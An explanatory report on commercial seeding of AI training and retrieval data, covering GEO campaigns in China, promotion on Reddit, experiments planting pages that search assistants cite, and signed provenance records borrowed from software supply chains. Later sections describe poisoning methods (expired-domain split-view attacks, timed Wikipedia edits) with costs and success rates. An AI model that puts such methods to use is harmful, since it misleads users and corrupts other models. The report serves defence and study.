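# Protecting pretraining data from commercial seeding with provenance, tiered trust and exclusion

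## How web pages become training data, and how software suppliers are checked

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Some sellers now engage in commercial seeding, which means publishing text, openly or covertly, so that language models will describe a product, company or service favorably. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose web archive feeds many corpora, has urged businesses on its blog to make sure that their content exists in AI training data.

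Software companies have a related problem. A program contains components from many outside suppliers, and a harmful change to one component reaches everyone who uses it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, more than 18,000 organisations installed a malicious update. Engineers have responded with fingerprints, signatures and signed records of how each component was made. Whether these practices can also protect training text depends on what happens to a web page on its way into a corpus, and on what the software checks establish.

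### From a web page to a corpus

Suppose a small blog compares hiking boots, and a few readers have left comments underneath. A crawler has to fetch the page before a model can learn from it. The best-known public crawler belongs to Common Crawl, which started in 2007 and publishes a new archive about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came from filtered Common Crawl data. The same page cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of them on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest crawl, which holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. About 768 million of the page addresses were new to the crawler.

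The boot page may never enter Common Crawl's dataset, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes as a sample of the web that generally includes only part of any one site. The crawler follows two rules that don't depend on who wrote a page. It gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's link structure, and it skips sites that exclude it in their robots.txt file, a plain-text notice to crawlers.

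If the crawler fetches the page, it stores the HTML that the server sent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl keeps the HTML as it is before any JavaScript, the code a browser uses to fill in parts of a page, runs. Automated advertisements load through JavaScript, so their text is missing from the archive. Readers' comments are usually in the HTML itself, so they are stored with the article.

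Each stored page has a header with a few facts about the fetch. The example on Common Crawl's *Get Started* page, for Wikipedia's article on Saturn, lists the web address, the time of the crawl, the server's IP address and two hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. It has no entry for an author. The page's text may well include a byline, but whoever writes the page can put any name there.

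The steps that turn crawled pages into training text are called a curation pipeline. They vary between developers, and few developers publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, does publish them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step in making Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Large commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently, so Dolma 3's pipeline is best read as one example.

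Ai2's team began with 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024 and used a tool named Resiliparse to extract the readable text from each page's HTML. This text is a small part of what a crawler collects. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of raw responses and 5.84 of extracted text for that month's crawl, both compressed. At this stage the boot page loses its menus and footer but keeps the review and often the comments.

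At this point the web text contained 252.6 billion documents, including many repeats because successive crawls had captured the same pages. Simple rules removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or internal repetition, and documents containing common spam phrases. A small classifier then filtered out documents it labelled as non-English. Together with some sentence-level rules, these filters discarded 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

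Duplicates went next, in three passes:

- The first pass computed a hash of each document's text and removed exact copies, which cut the collection by two thirds, to 12.8 billion.
- The second looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. Out of each group of near-copies, the team kept the one that Common Crawl had fetched most recently.
- The third removed long strings that recur across the corpus, mostly boilerplate. It took out 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

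The choice made in the second pass affects whether text can be traced to its source. If another site has copied the boot review, the version that survives may be the copy, and the address attached to it will be the copier's.

A further classifier scored each document for quality. The team had trained it to tell a sample of ordinary web pages apart from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so the score measures how much a document resembles a helpful answer. A clear, well-organised boot review can score well whether a hiker or the bootmaker's marketing agency wrote it. Graf and colleagues observe that such filters judge whole documents and that nobody designed them to detect planted text.

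The last step decides how much of each kind of text the model will see. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, making 480 groups. To set the proportions, they trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each did on a set of test tasks. They used the results to fit equations that predict the performance of any mixture, then searched for the best mixture that did not repeat scarce text too often. Within each topic they favoured the higher quality bands. In their example, they drop the lowest 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times, the most they allowed.

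The resulting mix has the following make-up.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 152 | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX source | 50.8 | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 | 0.04% |
| Total | 5,930 | 100% |

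The 76.1% understates the role of crawling. The FineMath pages also come from Common Crawl, which brings its share to nearly 79%. Ai2 collected the PDFs with its own crawler, aimed mainly at academic sites, so crawlers collected about 92% of the tokens in total. Graf and colleagues give a higher figure for Common Crawl alone, 97%, because they count documents in the larger pool from which Ai2 drew the mix, and web pages are short, so they make up a larger share of documents than of tokens. Totals also depend on how text is split into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trained other models on the same mix, counted 6.35 trillion. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with.

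### From the corpus to an assistant

In pretraining, the model works through the corpus and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more likely. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about six weeks on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The boot review's effect is now a minute change spread over many of the parameters. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, contrast such trained artifacts with program code. An engineer can work out how code behaves by reading it, but nobody can do that with a list of parameters. Removing a bad document's influence afterwards may mean training the model again from the start, which is why much of the interest in defences centres on the corpus.

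A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. After pretraining Olmo 3, Ai2 trained it on smaller, more selective collections, then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations how to respond to a user. Ai2 then trained most Olmo 3 models on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses. The boot review plays no direct part in these later stages, but what the model learned from it may still affect an answer about boots.

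Poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want the model to pass on particular claims or recommendations to its users from those who want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up. A bootmaker who plants reviews for a future model to learn from belongs to the first group. The term covers conduct ranging from a covert campaign of automated comments to a company's open effort to get its brochure into the next crawl.

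The same review can also reach a user through retrieval, in which a model reads web pages as it answers. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that training data shape the parameters and then stay fixed at the version the developer used, whereas the operator of a running system can refresh the documents it retrieves at any time without changing the model. If the blogger changes the verdict on Tuesday, an assistant that retrieves the page on Wednesday can repeat the new one. A model trained only on crawls up to December 2024 will not reflect the change until its developer trains it on newer text. Cleaning a pretraining corpus does not keep an assistant from retrieving a planted page.

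### How a user checks a software package

Software engineers can often learn a lot about a component before they run it. Suppose a developer maintains a small package that calculates sunrise times, and a weather company wants to use it. The developer keeps the source code in a public repository, where every revision has its own identifier. To make a release, a build service fetches one revision, adds the outside components the package needs, and packs everything into a single file. The company downloads that file from a public registry. It wants to know that this is the file the developer meant to release, and that nobody secretly added anything along the way.

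The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the code produces an entirely different hash. The company computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published. If they match, the files are the same. But the hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it.

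A digital signature deals with that weakness. The developer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the hash of the file. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly these data. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key, but one who steals the key can. In September 2025, a self-replicating program known as Shai-Hulud stole developers' login credentials, rather than signing keys, and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages on npm, a large registry of JavaScript code.

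The developer's signature covers the finished file but not how it was made. If someone tampers with the build, the developer may sign the result in good faith. Provenance supplies the missing history as a record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. For the sunrise package, the record would name the repository and the exact revision, the outside components, the build service, the commands it ran and the time. An unsigned record is weak evidence, because an attacker can write one too. The build service therefore turns the record into an attestation, a signed statement about an item, such as who built it, from what and how. Here, the attestation ties the hash of the finished file to the revision and the steps that produced it.

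The company's installer can now check automatically that the attestation was signed by a build service the company trusts, that the hash in the statement matches the downloaded file, and that the repository is the developer's own and not a lookalike. If an attacker builds a doctored copy on a laptop and uploads it under the package's name, the copy will have no valid attestation from the trusted service, and the installer will refuse it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for keeping and protecting such records.

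These checks don't show that the code is good. If the developer adds harmful code to the repository, the package will still pass every check, and the attestation will accurately record where that code came from. The company will at least know which revision contained it and whose repository it came from, and other users of the package can look for the same revision in their own systems.

All these checks depend on a producer whom the user can identify and a build step in which a machine turns known inputs into a file. A corpus has both by the time it is curated, since Ai2 is a known producer and its curation pipeline, whose code is published, is a kind of build. The original web pages have neither. An unknown person wrote the boot review, there is no record of anyone building or signing it, and its content may change without notice or a new version number, as Cesarano and Monperrus note of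 outside data sources in general. Can checks designed for software work for such text?

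## How sellers try to shape what models say

Whether such checks help depends partly on who plants promotional text and how. On 15 March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed AI assistants recommending a smart wristband that did not exist. According to *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (roughly, "The information contest behind an AI recommendation") in *Beijing Youth Daily* (2026), a company had entered the imaginary product into a commercial publishing system, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. When users then asked for a smart health wristband, some assistants included it in their lists.

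Sellers of this service call it generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web pages so that AI assistants will cite them and mention a client. The newspaper also described an obscure liquor brand that ran articles on small websites ranking itself above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and then appeared in several assistants' top-ten lists. It reported that other sellers invented product tests or doctors at leading hospitals.

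### The trade in China

The business continued after the broadcast. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily found that the publicity had made more people aware of it, and that agencies had mostly just changed their vocabulary, from offering to make a model recommend a product to offering "source management". Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital industry alliance, told the paper that agencies show their work by putting a buyer's question to an assistant before the campaign, when the brand doesn't appear, and again afterwards. If the brand then appears in the expected terms, the agency has more or less delivered. Many of the customers are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards.

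In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation by paying a GEO agency to publish two articles about a fictitious company. They noted which accounts posted the articles and searched for the other brands those accounts promoted. This led to more accounts and brands, and eventually to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion. They had proof of payment only for the two articles they ordered. For the rest, they inferred payment from patterns, such as several accounts posting about the same little-known brand on the same day, so the count probably includes some unpaid articles.

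Hardly anyone follows these accounts. On the video and article site Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, although many had names that suggested a news outlet or an expert. The articles reach the public through search engines and assistants. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles about one client, a bicycle maker, and many of the articles called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

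Tang and colleagues put similar questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Accounts in the network had published 4.5% of the cited pages that the team could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the client in question, but some of those pages are honest coverage. In a second set of questions, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of their answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. It is hard to say how much the campaigns contributed to the 52%, because some clients would have come up anyway and those that published more were no more likely to appear.

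The network also adapted. Rankings, the format the March broadcast had used as its example, fell from 50% of the promotional titles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. In early September, the bicycle maker's campaign switched almost overnight to "corrections", in which it called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing.

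### Posts on Reddit

American sellers have promoted products in an existing community instead of building a network of accounts. The news site 404 Media reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies sell peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, to people interested in fitness and longevity, sometimes on the grey market. The moderators said companies were secretly promoting these products on the forum because AI search engines increasingly take answers from Reddit. They called the practice answer engine optimisation (AEO), another name for GEO.

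The moderators could see the posts arriving, so their account is good evidence of an attempt, but it is weaker evidence of success because they cannot see what chatbots tell other people. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) investigated how such posts could affect deep-research agents, which are programs that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They found that agents researching a given topic often returned to the same few Reddit threads and other public pages, however a user phrased the question. A seller could therefore reach many users by adding a comment to one of those pages.

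The researchers tested this by intercepting search results on their way to three open-source agents, so they didn't have to post anything online that might mislead people. They added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the summary of one frequently used page. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the altered page came up in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the invented product or service appeared in the agent's report 38–51% of the time. Across all runs, the figure was 22–37%.

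The team later tested the agents on 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts, and one agent named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. They chose this subject after learning that supplement forums were fighting off AI-directed spam. Unlike a real seller's posts, the added words did not have to get past moderators or wait for a search engine to index them. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Commercial agents may differ a good deal from one another. On the same questions, sites with user posts supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's.

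### A concept nobody had heard of

Other researchers have published invented material on the live web. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote articles about an invented technical concept, an opinion on an existing debate, and an invented product. They placed each on nine publishing sites that AI search tools often cite, then questioned ten tools every day for a week. Southern (2026) reported on the experiment in October 2026 for the trade publication Search Engine Journal, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

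Eight of the ten tools cited the articles on the invented concept, including all four that mainly serve the English-language web. Only three tools cited the articles on each of the other two subjects. A tool could also cite an article without repeating its planted claims. Once a tool had started citing the product articles, it cited them in 36% of its answers, but fewer than 5% of the answers contained any of the distinctive details the researchers had planted.

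In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues published posts on ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and consumer products, using three sites for each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool, and the median subject was cited by five of the ten tools. Seeding an invented product can evidently work, but success seems to depend on the subject and the tool, and the team did not isolate the reasons.

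One likely reason is a lack of competition. A data void is a subject on which the web has little reliable information. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. Only about 27% of the answers that drew on the page warned the reader. An invented name is an extreme data void, since the planted page may be the only one that mentions it. A seller of running shoes competes with thousands of existing pages, so success rates for imaginary products probably overstate what that seller could achieve.

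Several well-known stunts are limited as evidence because they made claims that had little competing information. In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Claude did not. A contributor to the same publication got AI Overviews to describe a Google search update that had never happened, also within a day. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher whose fake deodorant brand ChatGPT recommended over real ones. That case is a little more worrying because deodorant is a crowded market.

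### Retrieval or training?

Nearly all of this works through retrieval, and the clearest sign is how quickly it happens. Liu and colleagues also bought a $14 package from a GEO provider to promote an invented research technique. The provider published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment, and within another hour ByteDance's assistant Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its details. Caucus AI, a firm that tracks what chatbots say about political candidates, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). No developer assembles a corpus and trains a model on it that quickly. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, the number of citations fell, though a few continued for the remaining four days of the test, perhaps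 because the tools were using stored copies.

People often miss this distinction in public discussion. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that people should draw it before anything else. Lian compared planting pages for retrieval to stocking the model's reference room with doctored papers. The pages do not change what the model has learned, and its answer may be different tomorrow.

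There is much less evidence that sellers target training data. Some businesses are probably interested, since Common Crawl has encouraged them to get their content into training data. But agencies sell a change that the client can see within days. A seller who targeted training would have to wait months for a new model, could not be sure that the text had survived the developer's filters, and would struggle to prove that it had made any difference.

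Text written for retrieval can end up in a training corpus by accident. Marketplace cites a Business Insider report in which Reddit's chief operating officer calls the site's comments "foundational" to training AI models. Planted articles also stay online for a long time. In Tang and colleagues' study, among clients with at least 50 articles, the median client's longest campaign ran for 196 days, long enough to overlap with about six of Common Crawl's monthly crawls. Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which AI-written promotion spreads across the web and later models retrieve it, cite it and train on it until a single source looks like many. Some of this text is probably already in training corpora, but these studies do not test whether it is.

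Proof that a seller's text reached a model through training would require finding the text in a corpus, or turning off an assistant's search and asking about a claim that appears only on planted pages. None of these cases includes either test. Liu and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues explicitly exclude training data from their studies, and Tang and colleagues questioned only assistants that search the web. Controlled experiments, described later, show what planted text can do to a model once it is in the corpus. Sellers have a motive and a large supply of text, but there is no confirmed case on record of one changing a trained model.

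### How a seller differs from a saboteur

The sellers in these cases behave quite differently from the saboteurs considered in much of the research on poisoning. The attacker Graf and colleagues describe, for example, hides both a trigger phrase and its author, and may need to succeed only once.

Most of them run ordinary businesses. Tang and colleagues found that 96% of the network's articles for lesser-known brands promoted everyday goods and services, including cat food, dehumidifiers and exam preparation. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, pornography and other illicit trades. There are exceptions, among them the grey-market peptide sellers and a stock-advice firm with a regulatory penalty. (Most of the answers about that firm mentioned the penalty, despite articles defending it.)

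A seller also has to reveal who benefits, because an article can't promote a bicycle maker without naming it, even if the account that posts it poses as a news outlet. The company may not know what its agency is doing. A seller doesn't need a hidden trigger, because the campaign is meant to work whenever a customer asks an ordinary question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best. The text may also be partly true, since the bicycles exist and some people probably like them.

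Sellers can afford repeated campaigns, and more than half of the 320 lesser-known clients came back for at least three. Their rivals can do the same, and GEO agencies also use the method to advertise themselves. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to recommend a GEO agency, 21 of 25 answers named one that the network promoted. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that competition can erode the gains in tests with several participants. It expresses low confidence that honest optimisation brings lasting benefits across different assistants. Together, sellers add a great deal of promotional text to the web, though each may gain little from it.

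One defence borrowed from software is to check that a publisher is a real, identifiable organisation. This would stop some of the fake news accounts, but the bicycle maker could pass the check under its own name.

### Where marketing ends

The mildest cases are ordinary marketing, in which people describe themselves openly and more or less accurately. Political campaigns can use the same method. The New York Times reported that Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, added a question-and-answer page to the campaign website after finding that chatbots gave voters only basic information. A chatbot that had recommended Lloyd's opponent then recommended Lloyd. Few people would object to a candidate updating a website, even if the result is a little unsettling.

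Undisclosed promotion is further along the scale. The bicycle articles concern a real company, but a reader cannot tell that they belong to a campaign. Fabrication, such as the wristband or the imaginary doctors, is at the far end. The scale measures both whether the reader can see who is behind a text and whether the text is true. A text can pass one test and fail the other, as when a company lies under its own name or an anonymous reviewer it pays tells the truth.

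People who use the word "poisoning" disagree about what it covers. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now advises on legal communications, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only test is whether the information is false, and that false praise counts as much as false criticism. Tang and colleagues follow China's rule that advertising must be identifiable, so they regard an unlabelled promotional article as covert advertising even if every word is accurate. Some practitioners speak of "white-hat" GEO, meaning making good content easier for AI systems to find without publishing falsehoods or spam.

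Sources also disagree about what counts as poisoning. China's internet regulator has described malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues apply the term to text that an agent merely retrieves. Under a narrower definition limited to training data, the wristband articles do not qualify on the available evidence, but a company's accurate, signed brochure could, which many marketers would find absurd. A false answer also doesn't necessarily mean that someone flooded the web with lies. Guerra and colleagues cite research attributing the presence of Kremlin-linked websites in chatbot answers to a shortage of better sources.

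The choice of definition affects what a corpus filter should remove. A filter for false claims would keep an accurate review that a company secretly paid for. One for undisclosed advertising would have to establish who paid, which is seldom clear from a page's text.

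## The case for signed records of where data came from

A developer can record where an article came from without determining who paid for it. Supporters of signed records therefore propose tracking training data with the hashes, signatures and attestations that software companies already use, so that a developer can establish which text went into a model, where a crawler found it and what each later step did to it.

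*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google (2024), makes the fullest argument for signed records. It compares training a model to building a program. The datasets and training software are the inputs, the training run is the build, and the model is the finished package. Since nobody can inspect a model's parameters as they would code, and retraining is expensive, the engineers conclude that a model needs a complete history that nobody can alter undetected. They advise developers to start keeping records early, because Google found it hard to add record-keeping to existing training workflows.

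Security agencies take much the same view. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to keep the history of their data in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The organisation should sign the original data, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. The guidance also advises buyers of outside datasets to strongly consider asking for a formal certification that the data contain nothing known to be compromised.

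NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of guidance by eight agencies, followed on 6 March 2026 and covers models, software and hardware as well as data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes the guidance as a revision and expansion of an earlier publication. The agencies tell organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and test them before use. They also caution that a hash shows that data match what the source published but can't reveal changes made before publication. This limitation matters a good deal for web text. The agencies say that methods for showing every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

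### Levels, attestations and ingredient lists

Google first wrote its rules for internal use, to prevent any employee from changing its running software alone. It published them as SLSA in 2021 and gave the standard to an industry foundation. Version 1.2 has two tracks. The build track grades how well a producer protects the record of a build, and SLSA's *Build* page defines the levels. The source track, new in this version, grades how the producer controls changes to the source code.

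| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists, though anyone could forge it | The producer keeps the code in a version control system |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The system preserves the full history and issues a record for each revision |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The system continuously enforces the owner's rules for changes |
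| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people review every change |

At build level 1, an attacker who swaps the sunrise package for a doctored copy after the build can also write a matching record. At level 2, checking the signature reveals the swap. Level 3 protects against an attacker who has got into the build itself, because the commands that run there cannot access the signing key.

SLSA's build track fits a curation pipeline reasonably well, but its source track fits the web badly. The boot reviewer keeps no public history of changes, and no second person approves them. Wikipedia keeps a full edit history, but people can change most articles without prior approval. SLSA also traces nothing back beyond the source, which it defines as something people directly wrote or reviewed. For a web corpus, the trail in practice begins when the crawler fetches the page.

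SLSA specifies what a record must contain and recommends in-toto attestations as the format. In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about any step in a supply chain. The owner of a pipeline can also use it to set out who may carry out each step and in what order, so a checker will notice if somebody skipped a filter. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which describes a system built at Intel for tracking models, suggests that in-toto may suit such checks across a model's whole history.

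None of this helps if people don't sign. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lets uploaders sign their models with long-lived keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because looking after the keys is a chore. They recommend Sigstore, a free public service that records signatures in a public log. It can use keys that expire shortly after signing, so developers don't have to guard a key for years.

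A bill of materials is a simpler record that lists what a product contains. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and data, and NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to require and maintain one. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer SLSA records, which also cover how a product was made, together with a model card, which is a short public description of a model. An ordinary bill of materials would do very little against commercial seeding. An accurate entry for the web text that Ai2 started with would be "104 Common Crawl archives", but nobody could tell from that entry whether the text included the boot review.

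### An attested corpus, step by step

Together, these recommendations form a fairly complete design. It starts at the crawl, where Common Crawl already stores hashes with each page. The crawler's operator would also sign each entry, so that anyone could later confirm that the operator vouched for it and that nobody has altered it since.

Signing billions of pages one at a time would be clumsy, so Spoczynski and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which lets one signature cover them all. The crawler hashes every page, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing one letter on any page changes the root. To prove that the boot page belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the path up to the signed root. The number of hashes needed grows only with the logarithm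 of the number of pages, so a proof for the November 2026 crawl, which has 2.20 billion pages, needs only 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

Each step in the curation pipeline then produces its own attestation. The one for text extraction would contain:

- the root of the tree that went in and the root of the tree that came out;
- the exact version of the extraction program and its settings;
- the time, the machine environment and the identity of the service that ran it.

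For a quality filter, the attestation also needs a hash of the classifier and the cut-off score. Otherwise, an insider who wanted more bicycle advertisements in the corpus could swap in a more lenient classifier and leave a record that looks correct. In Atlas, each attestation also includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain, so rewriting an early step breaks every later link.

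Extraction changes the text, so the hash of the clean review is unrelated to the hash of the original page, and the pipeline has to keep a table that connects the two. The NSA and its partners similarly recommend storing the result of any lasting change to an item as a new entry and documenting the change. If 40 sites carry the same review and the pipeline keeps one copy when it removes duplicates, the record should list the other 39 addresses. Without them, a developer who later learns that the review was planted on one site may not find the copy kept from another.

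Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how detailed the records should be. A developer could record only the name of each dataset, or could encode every item so that a checker can tell whether a particular one was used, which they note takes more space and effort. Dataset names alone are of little use against seeding, where a few thousand articles may sit among billions of ordinary pages. The space needed to encode every item seems manageable. A SHA-256 hash occupies 32 bytes, so the hashes of the roughly 3.15 billion web documents in Ai2's final mix would fill about 100 gigabytes, far less than the extracted text of a single monthly crawl. The tables that link documents across steps would be larger.

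Before training starts, the training program checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and confirms that approved services ran the expected steps in the expected order. If the database fails its check, the NSA and its partners advise stopping the run and auditing everything in it. If the corpus passes, training proceeds, and the training service signs a final attestation that links the hash of the finished model to the root of the corpus. This last link is hard to establish because many training programs let engineers add data or code during a run, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. A full record would require either a sealed environment that admits only listed inputs or a search through storage logs to find out what the run read.

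An auditor who arrives two years later can then prove that the model came from this corpus, that these filters ran in this order, and that the boot review was or wasn't in the corpus. Proving absence requires a tree sorted by hash, so that the developer can show the two neighbouring entries between which the review's hash would have to fall. That proof covers only one exact version of the review, because a copy with one extra comma has a different hash and could still be in the corpus. The auditor also can't learn from these records whether the boots are any good.

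The best evidence that such a system can run is still modest. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning (further training) two existing models, BERT (an older language model) and a program that reorders search results. Atlas performs each step inside a protected area of the processor, which signs the attestation, so even the company renting out the computers would struggle to falsify it. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, but these jobs were small compared with pretraining on a thousand graphics processors. Protection for such processors was still incomplete, and Spoczynski and colleagues left support for training spread over many machines to future work. A developer could get much of the benefit sooner by attesting only the curation pipeline, which finishes before the expensive training run begins.

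### Two attacks on shared datasets

The practical case for these records rests largely on one paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found two ways an outsider could be sure of getting planted material into a dataset. They did not alter any dataset or edit Wikipedia.

In split-view poisoning, the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. Many collections of captioned images are too large or too legally risky to distribute, so their curators publish a list of web addresses and captions instead, and each user downloads the images. Over time, some domains on the list expire. Anyone can then buy one and put a new image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the replacement.

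The attack is cheap. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Summarizing this work, the NSA and its partners put the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Even smaller shares can be enough. When the researchers trained an image model with 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, it misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. This test used image classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how a language model would respond to advertising. The researchers also bought some expired domains and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

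A hash stops the attack. The curator records a hash of each image when adding it to the list, and the user's program discards any download whose hash doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain can still serve a different image, but the program will reject it, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six of the datasets added such hashes.

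Checking hashes also discards harmless data, because websites change images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or compressed. Web pages with comments and changing menus would presumably match even less often.

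Language corpora mostly avoid the problem because Common Crawl distributes the stored pages themselves, and users can check their copies against the hashes made at the crawl. But those hashes can't detect changes made before the crawl. If a bootmaker buys the lapsed domain of a respected hiking blog in March and the crawler visits in April, the crawler will hash the bootmaker's text, and every later check will pass.

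### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other attack, frontrunning, exploits this gap. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which dataset builders use. At the time of the research, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day and covered the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and insert false text just beforehand. Even if an editor removed the text an hour later, it would remain in that copy permanently.

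To estimate how often this would work, Carlini and colleagues compared their predicted copying times with 18 months of edit records. About 32% of the reversals they identified came more than an hour after the edit. From the two distributions, they calculated that an attacker with good timing could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. They describe the timing assumptions behind the English figure as conservative, but add that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale. Such blocks matter less to a company that wants to alter three articles about its own industry.

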